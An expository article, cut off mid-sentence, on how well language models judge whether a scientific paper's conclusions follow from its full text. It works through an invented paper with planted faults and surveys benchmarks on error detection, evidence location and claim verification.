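# Can language models check whether a scientific paper's conclusions follow from its full text?

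## What it means for a conclusion to follow from a paper

A scientific paper is written to establish a few central claims, which usually appear in the abstract and again in the conclusion. The reasons for accepting them are elsewhere, in a methods section, a table, a proof, an appendix or another paper. To check a claim, a reader has to find the reasons for it and judge whether together they justify it.

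Referees, the scientists who review papers for journals and conferences, have long checked whether a paper's conclusions follow from its contents. Large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to read and write prose, mathematics and code, now do some of this checking. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in autumn 2025 in which the AAAI conference, a large yearly meeting on AI, attached one machine-written review to each of 22,977 submissions. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's tool read more than 4,700 papers for authors about to submit to two computer science conferences. It helps to define "follows" before asking how well such systems judge whether a conclusion follows, and a small made-up case makes that easier.

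### An invented paper

Suppose researchers propose a new way to train programs that label photographs. They write in the abstract that it makes 18% fewer errors than earlier methods. This figure comes from the results table, where the best earlier method mislabels 100 of 1,000 test photographs and the new one mislabels 82. The program did not see the test photographs during training, so its errors on them should indicate how well it will label new ones.

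One fault is that the settings, such as how fast the program learns, were chosen by trying forty combinations and keeping the one with the fewest errors on the test photographs, as the paper mentions in Appendix C. Another concerns a theorem in Section 3, which limits the errors the method can make on new pictures provided that the loss, a number measuring how wrong a prediction is, can never exceed some fixed ceiling. The experiments use a loss with no ceiling, yet the paper concludes that the theorem explains their good results. There is also a misprint, since the training time is 3.2 hours in the results table and 2.3 in the text.

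A dependency is the relation between a claim and a passage that must be right for the claim to stand. Written as a list, the dependencies of the invented paper look like this:

- The new method makes 18% fewer errors than earlier methods (abstract and conclusion). This rests on:
  - the error counts, 82 against 100 (results table), which rest on:
    - the 1,000 test photographs (data section)
    - the choice of settings (Appendix C), which rests on the same 1,000 test photographs
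    - the code of the best earlier method (cited work)
- The theorem explains the good results (conclusion). This rests on:
  - the theorem (Section 3), which rests on a bounded loss and on a lemma, a smaller proved statement, from a cited paper
  - the loss in the experiments (Section 4), which has no bound
- Training takes 3.2 hours (results table, a misprint for 2.3). Nothing else rests on this.

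The misprint is a surface fault, visible in one table cell, but the error in Appendix C is invalidating because it leaves a central claim without support. In the list, this error appears as a link from the settings to the wrong set of photographs.

### Papers as networks of claims

*Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments* (Park, 2026) proposes drawing a mathematical paper as a graph of which results depend on which. Park observes that this order can differ from the order of the pages, since a calculation in an appendix may support a theorem in the main text. A link from a lemma to a theorem means that the paper's proof of the theorem uses the lemma, though another proof might not need it. Park also distinguishes joint premises from alternative proofs, which a plain list of links does not do. If a theorem's only proof needs two lemmas, one false lemma leaves the theorem unsupported, but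 if the paper gives two independent proofs, the theorem still stands when one of them fails.

The same description fits empirical papers. *Large Knowledge Model* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to break papers into claims, premises, reasoning steps, the conditions under which a claim holds, and weak points that the argument depends on. For example, it breaks *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer design behind most current language models, into twelve chains of reasoning, each ending in one conclusion. Several components and an analysis of the computation required support the overall design, which then becomes a premise of the translation results. The graph includes a warning that the translation scores come from single training runs, without confidence intervals to show how much chance might have affected them.

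*Plato's Cave* (2026), by Kunzler Maldaner, Valle and colleagues, gives each passage of a paper one of ten roles, such as assumption, method, evidence or result, then scores it and lets a low score reduce trust in everything that depends on it. When a claim has several supports, the program can combine their scores by taking the minimum or the mean, among other rules. The minimum treats every support as necessary, while the mean lets a strong support make up for a failed one. The mean is therefore reasonable for two separate experiments but wrong for two steps of a proof.

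Such a network has no natural stopping point. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), a position paper that recommends claim graphs as a working tool, acknowledges that none is exhaustive, because reasons have further reasons and the chain may never end. In practice, someone has to decide where to stop. *CausalSmith* (2026), which presents a system for producing formally checked results in statistics, does this by marking each statement either as one the paper must prove or as one it takes from the literature. A typical finished result has about a hundred statements and a few hundred links.

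A conclusion follows from a paper if, taking the reported observations and cited results as given, the remaining support justifies the conclusion at its stated strength.

### What each kind of support demands

Proof is the strictest standard. Every step must follow from earlier ones, and a single gap that nobody can close leaves the theorem unproved. As Park stresses, a theorem's hypotheses must also hold wherever a paper applies it. The theorem in the invented paper may be correct, but a sentence in the conclusion wrongly applies it to experiments with an unbounded loss.

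Statistical inference is meant to go beyond the data, so a claim based on it can follow without being certain. For it to follow, the test must suit the data, the effect must be large compared with what chance produces, and the authors must not have chosen the data or the analysis by looking at the outcome. Appendix C shows that the authors broke the last condition. If the new method were no better than the old one, each of the forty combinations would mislabel 100 of 1,000 photographs on average. These counts would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 9.5, and the lowest of forty independent counts would be about 80, so luck alone could produce the authors' 82. In practice the forty counts would be somewhat correlated, since some photographs are hard under any settings, and luck would then explain less of the gain. The paper doesn't give enough information to work out how much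 less.

An observation supports a claim only if the authors measured the thing that the claim is about and recorded it consistently. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, gathered 91 errors that the authors of 83 recent papers had themselves acknowledged, and the collection shows how this goes wrong: values that differ between text and table, mislabelled materials, missing controls, the same image standing for two different things. Wrong derivations made up 37 of the 91. (The proportions say little about science at large, because Son and colleagues thinned out the duplicated images, which had swamped the collection.)

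When a paper cites another work to support a claim, the cited work must contain the result, and the conditions that result depends on must also hold in the new setting. A reader with only the citing paper can check whether it uses the result sensibly, but has to open the source to confirm that the result is there. Claims often draw on several kinds of support at once. In *SciDocBench*, a test of how models work with scientific documents, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that verifying one claim can take evidence from several tables and figures, or from other papers and code.

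### Following, being true, being reproducible and being new

Even if the new training method really does reduce errors by 18%, that claim does not follow from this paper. A conclusion can also follow from what a paper reports and still be false, as when a careful argument starts from faulty measurements.

Reproducing a result doesn't show that a conclusion follows from it. Anyone who reran the invented experiment with the same settings and photographs could get 82 errors every time, and the abstract would be no better supported. Traceability has the same limit. *Universal distance modes from DESI BAO and Type Ia supernovae* (2026), a cosmology paper, has an accompanying registry that connects each claim to its figures, stored numbers and code, and to the other claims it depends on. A reader can trace a printed number back to the line of code that computed it and find the dependencies much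 more easily, but must still judge whether the number justifies the claim.

Novelty depends on what other people have published, so a reader can't establish it from one paper alone. Biswas and colleagues therefore let the stage of their AAAI reviewer that judged significance search the web for related work, while the stage that judged correctness could run Python code to test mathematics.

### How a model reads a paper

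Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about three-quarters of an English word. The papers that Son and colleagues collected average 12,887 tokens, and the longest has 46,441. A model's context window is all the text it can draw on while it produces an answer, including the answer itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to "working memory". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a window of one million tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens, enough for about seventy papers of average length.

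A review system, meaning a model together with the program that feeds it the paper and collects its comments, can give the model the whole paper at once. The model then has access to every dependency, but it may not use them all well. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens, found that most gradually lose accuracy as inputs grow to 128,000 tokens, a range that covers single papers. Thirty models in *LEAPS* (2026) got worse at keeping track of things that change within a text as the text got longer. The three models tested in *General Decision Models* (2026) made least use of evidence near the middle of the input, even at lengths of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. None of these tests measured paper checking directly, but a checker needs to notice an awkward sentence in the middle of a long document. Jayaram and colleagues also note that a model reasoning at length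 about a hard proof fills its context window with its own working.

A model can also check a paper one passage at a time. OpenAIReview, an open-source review system, gives the model each passage with the neighboring text and a running summary of the definitions, equations, assumptions and claims so far. The model updates the summary after each passage, and at the end it merges duplicate comments. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with a single prompt containing the whole paper, using papers with errors planted in known places. With GPT-5.5, the single prompt caught 59.8% of the errors and OpenAIReview caught 71.6%. All six models tested caught more errors with OpenAIReview, by 12 to 25 percentage points. Shorter context may not fully explain the gain, because OpenAIReview also calls the model many more times, and the models ran with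 their reasoning mode off.

Evidence from other tasks also favors short contexts. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that leading models lose little or no accuracy on long tasks when they keep the context short and repeatedly condense what came before. When a model reads a paper this way, its check depends on what the summary keeps. If the summary omits that the 1,000 photographs were for testing only, the model will find nothing odd in Appendix C. Google's tool tries to avoid this by combining the two methods. It divides the paper by theme into segments, which need not be consecutive pages, and assigns each to a model that concentrates on that segment but has the full paper as context.

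A model can also work as an agent, choosing at each step whether to open a file, search for a term or run some code. This suits papers that come with a lot of material. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, gave agents access to the text, supplements, figures and code of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The median main text ran to 8,500 words, but one paper came with 8,285 code files. An agent can't read everything at that scale, and *PaperDoctor* (2026), which describes a system for checking papers against their code, calls it infeasible to feed both to a single model. The system instead runs separate checks that retrieve only the section, page image or piece of code they need. An agent has to identify what it needs, however, and experts in the study by Kim and colleagues found that the agents often lost track of content across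 long papers and supplementary files.

### Recall and precision

Two numbers describe how well a review system finds errors. Recall is the share of the known errors that it finds. Precision is the share of its reported errors that are real. Son and colleagues write them with TP for correct reports, FN for known errors that the system missed, and FP for false alarms:

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

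Suppose a system makes five comments on the invented paper. One points out the misprint, one points out the unbounded loss, and the other three are mistaken. The system has found two of the three known errors, so its recall is 67%. Two of its five comments are right, so its precision is 40%. It has missed the third error, the choice of settings in Appendix C. Another system that made a single comment, about that choice, would have a recall of only 33% but would be far more useful to someone deciding whether to believe the abstract.

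## Finding a claim and the passages it depends on

The error in Appendix C of the invented paper is easy to miss because nothing in the abstract points to it. A reader who starts from the 18% in the abstract has to find every other place where that claim appears, and then the definitions, assumptions and results it depends on. The reader also has to judge when nothing relevant is left to find.

### Tracing the 18%

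A search for "18%" finds the abstract and the conclusion but misses the results table, which gives only the error counts, 82 and 100. The reader must recognize that those counts express the same claim. Comparing the passages also shows how broadly the claim applies. The abstract contains the unqualified claim that the new method makes fewer errors than earlier ones, while the table covers one set of 1,000 photographs, on which the new method makes 18 fewer.

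The count of 82 depends on the program's settings as well as on the photographs, and the table doesn't show where the settings came from. An experienced reader knows that programs of this kind have settings that somebody must choose, and so looks for Appendix C. There the reader finds a mention of forty combinations and the test photographs, and then has to check the data section to confirm that these are the same 1,000. The reader has gone from the abstract to the table, then to the appendix, then to the data section. Each of these lookups is a hop, which means that the next step needs its result.

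The claim about the theorem requires a different kind of search, because the word "bounded" may not appear in Section 4. The reader has to look at the formula for the loss there and see that nothing limits how large its value can get.

Knowing when to stop is harder. One rule is to follow every branch until it ends in a reported observation or a cited result, but readers can apply it only to the branches they think of. Someone who never wondered about the settings would finish all the others and think the search was complete. Wu and colleagues give a small example from SciDocBench. They asked Claude Opus 5 to audit a table with three wrong numbers. It found two, missed a mean printed as 47.8 that should have been 47.3, and added a complaint about the highlighting. Correctly recomputing every mean in the table would have exposed the third error, but a checker that has already found two may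 stop too early.

### Searching and scanning

In *Not Search, But Scan*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of task, searching and scanning, and argue that most tests of how models read papers cover only searching. A model can answer "How did the authors choose the settings?" by searching for passages about settings and reading them. Scanning is needed for a question like "Is anything wrong with this paper?", which has no specific target, so any sentence might matter.

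ScholScan tests scanning with 1,800 questions about 715 papers in 13 natural-science fields. A model gets one or more complete papers and a question that doesn't point to the error. For some questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro planted errors in accepted papers through coordinated edits to sentences in several sections, or planted misreadings of cited papers. For others, it extracted errors that referees had described in public reviews of rejected conference submissions. Ten experts reviewed 3,500 candidate questions, discarded 1,700 and revised 1,541 of the remaining 1,800.

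ScholScan gives credit for the route to an error as well as for the error itself:

Score = detection × √(location × reasoning) × penalty

Detection is 1 if the model reports the target error and 0 otherwise. Location measures how well the passages the model cites match the ones the experts marked. Reasoning is the square of the share of the experts' steps that the model reproduces in order. The penalty factor is 0.9 if the model reports one unrelated error and 0.81 if it reports two, then drops to about 0.44 for three and 0.15 for four. Suppose a model finds the target error, cites one of the two relevant passages, reproduces two of three reasoning steps and reports one unrelated error. It scores 0.49, or 49 on the 100-point scale that Li and colleagues use.

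The best average score was 30.3, from Gemini 2.5 Pro working on extracted text. With images of the pages, the best was 19.2, from GPT-5. A model scores 0 when it misses the target and at most 100 when it finds it, so Gemini 2.5 Pro must have found the target in at least 30.3% of the questions, and probably in many more. The penalty may sometimes be unfair, because an accepted paper with a planted error can also contain natural errors, and a model loses marks for reporting one. All fifteen models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

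The differences between kinds of error may last longer than the average scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.6 on errors in handling data and 10.3 on errors in computation and formulas. Extracting text from a page can garble its formulas, and GPT-5 scored 4.7 on computation with extracted text but 13.8 with page images. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 10.3 with text to 4.6 with images, so page images don't reliably solve the problem.

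Retrieval is a common remedy for long documents. A separate program picks out the passages most similar to the question, and the model reads only those. This suits searching, but in scanning the question gives the program almost nothing to match, and Li and colleagues found that retrieval rarely helped. The best of the four text methods they tried placed just under half of the needed evidence among its first five results. With it, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 16.7, against 17.4 when it read the whole paper. On page images, one method scored 10.9 against a baseline of 7.0 by alternating between looking and reasoning about what it had found, which is closer to how a reader gets to Appendix C.

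Li and colleagues also gave Qwen3 exactly the evidence it needed, but its score rose only to 24.5, so finding the evidence was far from the only difficulty. Scores fell steadily as questions required more reasoning steps. The number of places containing evidence had a weaker and less regular effect, which may partly be because the scoring forgives some missing evidence. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes went through eight times as much evidence as the experts' answers used and still got the question wrong.

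### From the page to the answer

A model can answer wrongly because it opened the wrong page or because it misread the right one. *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases by making the model show how it reached its answer. For each question, the model must list the pages that hold the evidence, draw a box around the relevant region of each page, state the facts it read there, and then answer. For the invented paper, the model would have to give the page of Appendix C, box the sentence about the forty combinations, and state that the authors compared them on the test photographs.

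DocScope has 1,124 questions about 273 PDFs, which average 51 pages and are not limited to scientific papers. The questions specify what to find, so the benchmark tests searching. Thirteen people marked the correct pages, regions and facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most correct answers, 78.9%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 87.6 for pages but 39.7 for regions. Of the facts it stated, 68.7% agreed with the document.

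Correct answers often came with poor evidence. GPT-5.4 had the highest share of correct answers backed by a complete chain of pages, regions and facts, at 29%. Another 52% had partly reliable chains, and 19% had completely unreliable ones. The model did not necessarily guess in the other 71% of cases, because it may have read the right table cell and still drawn the box badly. An experiment by Feng and colleagues supports this reading. Giving four models the correct regions, on top of the correct pages, barely improved their answers. Giving them the correct facts helped most, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reached 92.0%. The researchers also reviewed nearly 200 wrong responses and found that models that had located the evidence mostly went wrong by misreading tables, charts and other visual elements.

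Accuracy also fell as the gaps between the relevant pages grew and as the evidence split into more separate clusters. The total number of relevant pages had a less consistent effect. This suggests that models would have trouble catching a problem like the choice of settings, where an appendix undermines a number reported many pages earlier.

SciDocBench comes closer to paper checking, since it uses 116 scientific papers and some of its questions require finding the figure, table or passage that supports a claim. The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 5, scored 62.6 out of 100 overall. The group of tasks that includes locating evidence had the lowest average across models, 46.5, while the group on checking evidence had the highest, 62.7. This gap is weak evidence that models check evidence better than they find it, because only seven of the 41 questions in the lower group involve locating evidence.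 The others cover skills such as identifying reading order and the role of citations, and Wu and colleagues give no separate score for locating evidence. They also removed every question that four strong models all answered correctly, so the scores describe performance on hard questions.

### Giving a model less text

If irrelevant text makes a model less accurate, it might do better with a few well-chosen paragraphs than with the whole paper. Koneru, Wu and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles*, tested this on 2,257 papers from the social and behavioral sciences, which average about 18,000 tokens. Given a finding from the abstract, the model had to locate the matching hypothesis in the body of the paper, and then the statistical result that bears on it.

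The table gives F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over four models.

| What the model read | Hypothesis | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Five paragraphs, simple retrieval | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Twenty paragraphs, simple retrieval | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Five paragraphs, best retrieval | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| The correct paragraph only | 0.73 | 0.52 |

Giving models less text clearly helped with hypotheses. With statistical evidence, the choice of paragraphs mattered more, and five paragraphs chosen by simple retrieval gave worse results than the full paper. These are averages, and the models differed widely. Compared with the full text, the best retrieval raised GPT-4o mini's evidence score from 0.18 to 0.35 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.35 to 0.30. A model that handles long inputs well may lose more from a missing paragraph than it gains from a shorter text.

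In one failure, the correct evidence was that people described members of another group less often in terms of their basic mental states, 9.7% against 27.6%. The model instead returned a result from the same paper about complex mental states, 0.5% against 3.6%. This result had the same kind of statistic, groups and direction as the correct one, but it was about a different effect. Finding the right passage is hard because much of a scientific paper consists of passages that almost match the claim, and retrieval by similarity is bad at telling them apart.

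The low scores are partly due to the set-up. All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Koneru and colleagues also removed tables, figures and equations, where many papers put their statistics, and counted only one hypothesis and one result per paper as correct. Still, a score of 0.52 even when the model had the correct paragraph suggests, like the experiment with DocScope, that a model can find the right passage and fail to take the right facts from it.

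Another argument for shorter inputs, that models neglect the middle of long ones, no longer holds for every model or task. Nelson Liu and colleagues reported this weakness, known as "lost in the middle", in 2023. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash could look up simple facts anywhere in a document, even one that nearly filled its context window. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) shows the weakness shrinking in one model, Hunyuan-A13B, as it trained on more long texts.

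In harder tests, models still tend to do worse when the target is in the middle of a long input, particularly when the surrounding text resembles it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, hid a school mathematics problem among other problems in inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. When the other problems had worked solutions, three of the four newest models did about as well with the target in the middle as at the end, even at the longest length. When the other problems had no solutions, all four did worse in the middle, by 16 to 56 percentage points. Some of that drop may reflect confusion over which problem to solve, since repeating the target at the end of an 8,000-token input almost removed it. Position also seems to affect drawing inferences more than looking up facts. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Claude 4.5 Haiku's accuracy on inferences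 fell to nearly 50% around the middle of the input, while two other models extracted stated facts almost perfectly at every depth. In *MGAL* (2026), models did worse in the middle when they had to supply a missing word or paragraph, but most did best there when they had to supply a missing sentence, apparently because they relied on superficial cues.

In a paper of ordinary length, the position of Appendix C is by itself a weak reason to expect a current model to overlook it. A better reason is that the relevant passage resembles the text around it.

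### Long chains of lookups

Reaching the fault in the invented paper took three hops. The best recent count of how many hops realistic questions need comes from *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, November 2026), which examined 2,485 tasks using business and professional documents with a median length of 27 pages. Experts wrote the tasks from their own recent work.

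| Hops needed | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.1% |
| 2 | 19.0% |
| 3 | 12.6% |
| 4 or 5 | 15.0% |
| 6 to 9 | 12.0% |
| 10 or more | 12.4% |

70.9% of the tasks needed at least two hops. In a typical hop, the model uses a serial number to select a wiring diagram, or a footnote to find out which cases a table row covers. A third of the tasks depended mainly on charts, drawings or maps. The best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 38.5% of the tasks on the first try, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

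Mehta and colleagues then trained Kimi-K2.7, a model whose parameters anyone can download, on 1,465 such tasks. In the first round, the model learned from its own answers, which it scored while it could see written feedback on an earlier attempt. In the second, it answered each question eight times and earned a reward for the items it satisfied on an expert's checklist. On 100 tasks kept out of training, the share of answers that satisfied every item rose from 11.0% to 24.5%, and the answers did not get longer. On the 19 longest inputs, the share rose from 10.5% to 30.3%.

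Mehta and colleagues compared five pairs of answers from before and after training, and in all five the trained model had corrected an error of scope. For example, the model used the serial number to select the right wiring diagram before tracing a wire, and it limited a search about medication to the table named in the question. Five pairs are too few to show how common such corrections were, but catching the unbounded loss in the invented paper takes the same skill.

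Only 247 of the 2,485 tasks came from science and research. The rest came from fields such as insurance, construction and law, so the hop counts and pass rates don't carry over directly to scientific papers. The questions also specify what to find, so the model doesn't have to do the scanning. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SCIMDR*, applied related training to scientific papers. They had a model write questions and worked answers from short passages, where mistakes are less likely, then put each question back into its full paper and added the steps for locating the evidence. Two small models trained on the resulting 300,000 examples improved on several tests, including one with 907 questions that graduate students wrote about full papers.

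Long chains are hard partly because small errors compound. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, and the steps succeed or fail independently, the whole chain is right with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or about 60% of the time. At 99% per step the figure is about 90%, so a modest gain in the reliability of single steps makes a large difference to long chains.

Failures probably aren't independent, though. They likely cluster, since a badly organized paper makes every lookup harder. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right in half of all papers and 91% in the other half. Its average is still 95%, but it now completes about 65% of ten-step chains. With the same average, it could complete as few as 50%, if no chain contained more than one failure, or as many as 95%, if all the failures fell in the same 5% of papers.

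The results from Mehta and colleagues suggest that a model mostly fails the same tasks from one attempt to the next. When GPT-5.6 Sol had three tries at each task, it passed 48.7% of them at least once. If every task had the same 38.5% chance on every try and the tries were independent, it would have passed about 77% at least once. Running a checker several times may therefore help less than it would if the tries were independent.

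A model can also recover from a bad step. If it opens the wrong table, the numbers there won't match the abstract, and it can go back. But if it doesn't check the settings, it won't see a mismatch, because the numbers it does look up will all agree.

A model also needs fewer correct steps to report a fault than to confirm a claim. To report the fault in Appendix C, it has to get one chain of three hops right, which would happen 86% of the time if the steps were independent and it got each one right 95% of the time. To confirm the 18%, it has to follow every branch beneath that number without missing anything.

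## Judging whether those passages support the claim

After finding the passages that a claim depends on, a reader still has to judge whether they give enough reason to accept the claim as worded. Most tests of this skill allow three verdicts. A passage supports a claim if anyone who accepts the passage should also accept the claim, and contradicts it if accepting the passage means rejecting the claim. If the claim could still be true or false, the verdict is "not enough information". These verdicts take the reported numbers as given, and recomputing them is a separate check.

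In *Fact or Fiction*, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) applied this general fact-checking scheme to science. For their dataset, SciFact, annotators compared 1,409 claims, mostly about biomedicine, with the abstracts of cited papers. When an abstract supported or contradicted a claim, the annotators also marked a minimal set of sentences that justified the verdict. Wadden and colleagues chose abstracts over full papers partly because annotators in earlier full-document projects had often disagreed.

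The first systems picked out likely evidence sentences and judged the claim from those alone. *MultiVerS* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2021) had the model read the whole abstract before giving a verdict, because the words that limit a finding are often in another sentence. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence reports no evidence for discouraging the use of ibuprofen. That sentence counts against the claim that ibuprofen worsens COVID-19 only because the rest of the abstract shows that the subject is COVID-19.

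### Hard cases

The verdicts are harder to apply when a claim is partly right. For example, the claim in the invented paper's abstract covers more than the one set of photographs that the authors tested. Leaving aside how they chose the settings, the results table supports the claim for photographs like those, but there is not enough information about other kinds. The table doesn't contradict the broader claim, since the method may well do better on those other kinds too.

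A result that holds only for a subgroup can lead to any of the three labels, depending on how the claim is worded. Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure by 8 points in patients over 65 and makes no difference in younger ones. This supports the claim that the drug works in patients over 65 and contradicts the claim that it works at every age. "The drug lowers blood pressure" is harder to label, because it is true on average across the trial but false for the younger patients. The useful response is to point out the missing qualifier, which a model can't do by choosing one of the three labels.

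The verdict is clearer when a paper reports a correlation as a cause. If a survey finds that students who sleep longer get better marks, and the paper concludes that longer sleep improves marks, the verdict is "not enough information". Longer sleep may improve marks, but the survey would find the same pattern if lower stress helped students both sleep longer and get better marks.

When someone checks a claim against only an abstract, a verdict of "not enough information" is a reason to open the full paper. If they have already read the whole paper and are checking its own central claim, the same verdict means that the conclusion doesn't follow. Most overclaims and unsupported causal claims fall under this verdict, so a model that rarely gives it will miss them.

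A model can also be too strict. Zhang and Abernethy (2024), in *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature with Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI models 250 statements from journal articles along with information about the papers they cited. The models could answer that a statement was fully supported, that it was unsupported, or that it had a minor error that did not defeat its purpose. With only the title and abstract of the cited paper, GPT-4o recognized 92% of the unsupported statements but only 14% of the fully supported ones. The latter figure rose to 59% when it had the whole PDF. GPT-4 Turbo marked down a sentence that cited a paper for its data on South China because the paper did not cover Greenland and Svalbard, which the sentence also mentioned. A human reader would first work out which part of the sentence the citation was for.

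### From the abstract to the passage

Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPSCIVERIFY*, describe a system that goes beyond the abstract only when it has to. Given a claim and the paper it cites, DeepSciVerify works as follows:

1. A language model splits the citation into its parts, such as title and identifier, and the program uses them to fetch the abstract from databases such as PubMed.
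2. GPT-5.4 compares the claim with the abstract and gives one of the three verdicts. If the verdict is "supports" or "contradicts", the program stops there.
3. Otherwise the program looks for the full text, cuts it into chunks, and turns the claim and each chunk into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning. It keeps up to two chunks whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the claim's.
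4. GPT-4 reads those chunks, with the abstract as background, and gives the final verdict.

Sadeghi and colleagues use two models because some models give a definite verdict more readily than others. They compared four on 565 claims, showing them only the abstracts. GPT-5.4 correctly identified 81% of the "not enough information" claims, but it also gave that verdict to a third of the supported claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called 34% of the "not enough information" claims supported. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was the most balanced. A cautious model suits the second step, where an unnecessary "not enough information" only leads to more reading.

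The third verdict also accounts for most of the models' errors. On the test claims that abstracts settled, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 93% of the time when it could choose only between support and contradiction. On the full test set, with all three verdicts available, it was right 81% of the time.

DeepSciVerify settled 61 of the 91 test claims on the abstract, 57 of them correctly. It checked the other 30 against the full text, which changed 13 verdicts from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. The remaining 10 stayed undecided, correctly in nine cases. In total, 79 verdicts were correct, or about 87%, against 82% for GPT-4 with abstracts alone. The difference is about four claims, so chance could explain it.

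The answer key also has a problem. The test claims come from SciFact, whose annotators read only abstracts, so "not enough information" means that the abstract doesn't settle the claim. If the full text does settle it, DeepSciVerify is marked wrong for a correct answer, which may explain some of the 7 new errors. According to the key, the abstracts of the 13 corrected claims already contained the evidence, so rereading the abstract may have helped GPT-4 as much as the passages did.

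### Noticing, reporting and giving weight

In these tests, the model receives a claim and returns a verdict. A model that reviews a paper must identify, without being prompted, a passage that fails to support a claim, then report the problem and give it enough weight to affect the overall judgment. With the invented paper, a model might identify that the authors compared forty settings on the test photographs but leave this out of its review and request more experiments instead. Or it might mention the settings as a minor point and still recommend acceptance.

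The wording of the request affects at least the first two of these. In a pilot for *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) found that GPT-4 gave much more useful answers to specific questions, such as whether a paper contained an error, than to a request for a review. They then wrote 13 short computer science papers, each with one deliberate error, and asked GPT-4 to check the claims. They used three prompts, collected three answers to each, and counted an error as found if any of the nine answers identified it. GPT-4 found 7 of the 13 errors. It found 5 with a plain request and all 7 when given the paper a few sentences at a time. The six papers whose errors it missed did not include full proofs, so it would have needed outside knowledge to see that the claims were false. All three prompts asked about errors, so only the pilot compared specific questions with a request for a review.

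A larger comparison comes from an August 2026 audit, Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*. Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference, and left the contradicting evidence in place elsewhere in each paper. The errors fall into three categories:

- Numbers and strength of claims. A speed-up of 2.25 times becomes 2.5 times in the abstract but not in the results, or "performs comparably" becomes "consistently surpasses". Some edits call a result significant while giving a p-value of 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05.
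- Logic and trends. The authors now train and test on the same data, though the set-up section describes separate sets, or accuracy falls where the tables show it rising.
- Figures. The text describes a falling curve as rising. Nine of these errors were detectable only by looking at the image.

Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed the papers. A review counted as catching an error only if it identified where the error was and what was wrong. The table shows the share of errors the models caught in ordinary reviews when given the text without the figures.

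| Inserted error | Pixtral-Large | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim | 67% | 28% |
| Conflicting numbers | 36% | 1% |
| Reversed trend | 0% | 0% |
| All errors | 18% | 11% |

A reader can spot the bad p-value in a single sentence, but has to compare separate passages to spot a reversed trend. Detection rates fell when the models were also given the figures, and neither model reliably checked a visual error against its image. Across all conditions, ordinary reviews caught 12.1% of the errors. The rate rose to 22.2% when Alharbi added an instruction to check the abstract against the results and the text against the figures.

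Alharbi does not compare the scores of reviews that caught an error with those of reviews that missed it, so the audit does not show whether catching an error affected the score. The models' scores are unlikely to reflect a single error, because they barely separate bad papers from good ones. Human referees gave the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8, while the two models, reading only the text, gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. Qwen2.5-VL also acted as editor, with access to the reviews and the full paper. Its decisions were no better than accepting every paper with an average score of at least 6, a rule that would accept nearly every paper because the averages were above 7.

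### Altered findings, results and conclusions

In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) treat an empirical paper as a hierarchy in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support a finding. They used GPT-4o mini to break one of these links at a time in 133 accepted AI papers.

The model damaged findings by turning a correlation into a cause, reversing the direction of a cause, or removing a condition. It damaged conclusions by adding something that the experiments had not shown. For example, one paper reported a 5% gain in accuracy, and the altered version also mentioned "an even greater improvement of 7%". It damaged results by weakening or negating them while leaving the conclusion alone, as when a consistency score of 0.907 became 0.807. These changes produced 391 damaged versions.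 Dycke and Gurevych also made 540 harmless versions with changes such as British spelling, small language mistakes or a different layout.

Twelve combinations of model and review method then reviewed the original papers and all the altered versions. If a reviewer takes faulty reasoning into account, its reviews of the damaged papers should contain more comments about soundness, fewer positive statements and lower scores. None of the twelve showed a significant difference between the effects of the damaging and harmless edits on any of these measures.

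To check that their method could detect a reaction, Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial reviewer. It paraphrased the review of the original paper and, for damaged versions only, added a comment about the error and lowered the score. They compared reviewers with the ratio

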